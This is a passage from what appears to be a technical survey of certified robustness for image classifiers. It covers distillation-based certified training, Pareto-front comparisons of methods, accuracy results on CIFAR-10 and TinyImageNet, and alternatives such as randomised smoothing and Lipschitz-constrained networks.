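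*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduces CC-Dist, which adds an imitation term to the CC-IBP loss. The term compares the student's features (the values entering its last linear layer) with the teacher's features for the unperturbed image. For each feature, it mixes the student's value at the attack point with each end of the feature's interval, using the same α as CC-IBP. It then adds the squared distance from the teacher's value to the further of the two mixed values. As α increases, the student goes from imitating the teacher mainly at the attack point to imitating it across the whole interval.

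Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, leave the intervals out of the imitation. Their AD-CERT loss is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}(x_{\mathrm{adv}})\big)+\alpha\,L(m_{\mathrm{IBP}}).$$

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's class probabilities for the clean image and the student's for the attacked one. It replaces the attack loss in MTL-IBP. Cross-entropy with a hard label always falls as the margin grows, whereas the divergence is smallest at a finite margin. If the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the best margin between the student's logits for them is ln 2, or about 0.69. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother, though they did not isolate that effect.

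The students can be certified even though their teachers mostly can't. On the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, De Palma's verifier certified 64.4% for the student and 1.2% for the teacher. Both students have an interval term in their loss, and certifying them doesn't involve the teacher. Over six runs at this radius, CC-Dist averaged 81.59% clean accuracy and 64.43% certified accuracy, compared with 79.83% and 63.51% for CC-IBP alone. At 8/255, only clean accuracy clearly improved.

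Melis and colleagues also ran CC-Dist in their own software, where it certified 59.80% at 2/255, against 65.20% for AD-CERT. But De Palma's runs of CC-Dist averaged 64.43%, so most of that gap probably comes from the teacher or the tuning, as Melis and colleagues partly acknowledge.

### Comparing whole trade-offs

Every interval-based method has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so comparing one network from each method gives a result that depends on the settings each researcher chose. Kaulen and colleagues propose instead comparing the methods' Pareto fronts, the settings at which neither accuracy can be improved without lowering the other. To find them, they gave each method 300 automated trials per benchmark, using fast verifiers during the search and branch and bound for the final networks.

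Older methods perform better than earlier results suggested. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, CROWN-IBP reached 76.33% clean and 60.94% certified accuracy, up from a previous best of 67.60% and 57.11%. One reason for the lower previous results is that researchers after Gowal and colleagues had dropped their gradual shift from ordinary to certified loss. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, well-tuned IBP reached 94.00% certified accuracy, about the same as AD-CERT's 93.98%.

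Newer methods are still clearly better at small radii, where SABR did best at high clean accuracy and MTL-IBP gave the strongest certificates. At 8/255, all four methods contributed to the combined front and the differences were small. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled.

They also criticise the field's habit of tuning on the test set, which they followed in their main experiments to keep their results comparable. When they held out a fifth of the training set for tuning instead, every method did worse on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Training on fewer images may explain some of the drop. But picking the best of 300 networks on 10,000 test images also widens the Hoeffding margin in the section on unseen data from 1.2 to 2.1 points, and many published improvements are smaller than that.

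### Current accuracy

The table gives recent results for ℓ∞ balls. The CC-Dist figures are averages over six runs, and the others are for single networks. "Retuned" marks results from Kaulen and colleagues. SortNet is a network without ReLUs, described at the end of this section. The PGD rows show De Palma's teacher networks, whose certified accuracy was measured on only the first 500 test images. AutoAttack is the standard combination of attacks described earlier.

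| Benchmark | Training | Clean | Certified | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 68.39% |
| | CC-Dist | 81.59% | 64.43% | 70.62% |
| | MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.87% | 64.54% | – |
| | SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% | – |
| | PGD | 88.23% | 1.2% | 73.26% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% | 36.69% |
| | CC-Dist | 55.18% | 35.05% | 36.40% |
| | IBP, retuned | 50.98% | 35.35% | – |
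| | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% | – |
| | PGD | 78.16% | 0.0% | 41.62% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 28.19% | 31.14% |
| | CC-Dist | 43.86% | 27.61% | 32.30% |
| | MTL-IBP, retuned | 39.75% | 30.67% | – |
| | SortNet | 25.69% | 18.18% | – |
| | PGD | 47.18% | 17.4% | 34.17% |

On TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, the retuned version of a 2023 method has higher certified accuracy than either distillation method, which supports Kaulen and colleagues' point about tuning.

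Wong and colleagues' best single networks from 2018 had certified accuracies of 53.89% at 2/255 and 21.78% at 8/255, and both figures have since risen by 11 to 19 points. Most of the remaining shortfall now comes from training rather than verification. Certified training produces clean accuracy almost 25 points lower than PGD training does. A perfect verifier would add less than one point to the AD-CERT network's certified accuracy at 8/255, because the network's true worst-case accuracy lies between 35.84% and 36.69%.

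The PGD rows understate what unproven defences can do, because these networks have the same modest architecture as the certified ones. Among the five CIFAR-10 networks that Bai and colleagues tested at 8/255, the most robust kept 71% accuracy under norm-ball attacks, compared with the table's highest certified accuracy of 40.39% at that radius.

The difference is even larger on ImageNet. In 2023, De Palma and colleagues cited a network with 57.70% accuracy under attack at a radius of 4/255. The best certified accuracy at the time was 9.54%, at a radius of 1/255 and on images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. CC-Dist has since raised this to 14.12%.

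### When certified training makes a network less robust

A certificate gives a lower bound on a network's accuracy under attack, but another network without certificates may be harder to attack in practice. In 2023, De Bartolomeis and colleagues compared PGD training with four kinds of certified training, testing all the networks with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, the best certified method had an error rate up to 25 percentage points higher than PGD training on clean images, and up to 15 points higher under attack. On TinyImageNet, the differences reached 35 and 20 points. The exception was MNIST with ℓ∞ attacks, where the best certified method had a lower error rate under attack.

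The gap between polytope training and PGD training widened with a larger radius, and also when the attacker could use more directions or the classes were closer together. De Bartolomeis and colleagues limited the attacker to a set of random directions, then added more while keeping the perturbation lengths the same. This made it more likely that some direction pointed towards the decision boundary, and polytope training fell further behind PGD training. On synthetic data consisting of two concentric spheres, moving the spheres closer together increased the gap in robust error to as much as 35 points.

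Newer methods have narrowed the accuracy gap under attack. In De Palma's comparison of single students with their teachers on CIFAR-10, the CC-Dist student was less accurate than the PGD network under AutoAttack by 2.6 points at 2/255 and 4.8 points at 8/255. MNIST remains an exception. At ε = 0.3, Melis and colleagues' student was more accurate under AutoAttack than its teacher, at 94.64% against 93.83%. On clean CIFAR-10 images, De Palma's 8/255 student was still 23 points behind its teacher.

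### Certificates without relaxed ReLUs

Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the input and returns the class that the network predicts most often, so it doesn't need to bound the network. If the network predicts that class with probability at least $p>\tfrac12$ under the noise, the smoothed prediction can't change within an ℓ2 radius of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and $p=0.99$, the radius is 1.16. Since $p$ is estimated by sampling, the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence, and each prediction takes many runs of the network. Jovanović and colleagues note that smoothing scales better than convex relaxations. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified 49% of ImageNet test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 in 2019, and Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues reached 71%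 in 2022 by removing the noise with a pretrained model before classifying. These figures are not comparable with those in the table, because on a 224 × 224 colour image an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 contains an ℓ∞ ball of radius only about 0.33/255.

Lipschitz-constrained networks build the bound into the architecture. If no score can change by more than the ℓ∞ distance the input moves, an attacker can reduce a margin by at most 2ε. A margin above 2ε (about 0.063 at ε = 8/255) therefore certifies the prediction deterministically, and checking it takes one run of the network. SortNet, the best network of this kind for ℓ∞ balls according to De Palma, beats every ReLU network in the table at 8/255 but falls well behind them at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limitation at the larger radius. Lipschitz constraints also work well for ℓ2 balls, and adding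 generated training images has improved the results.
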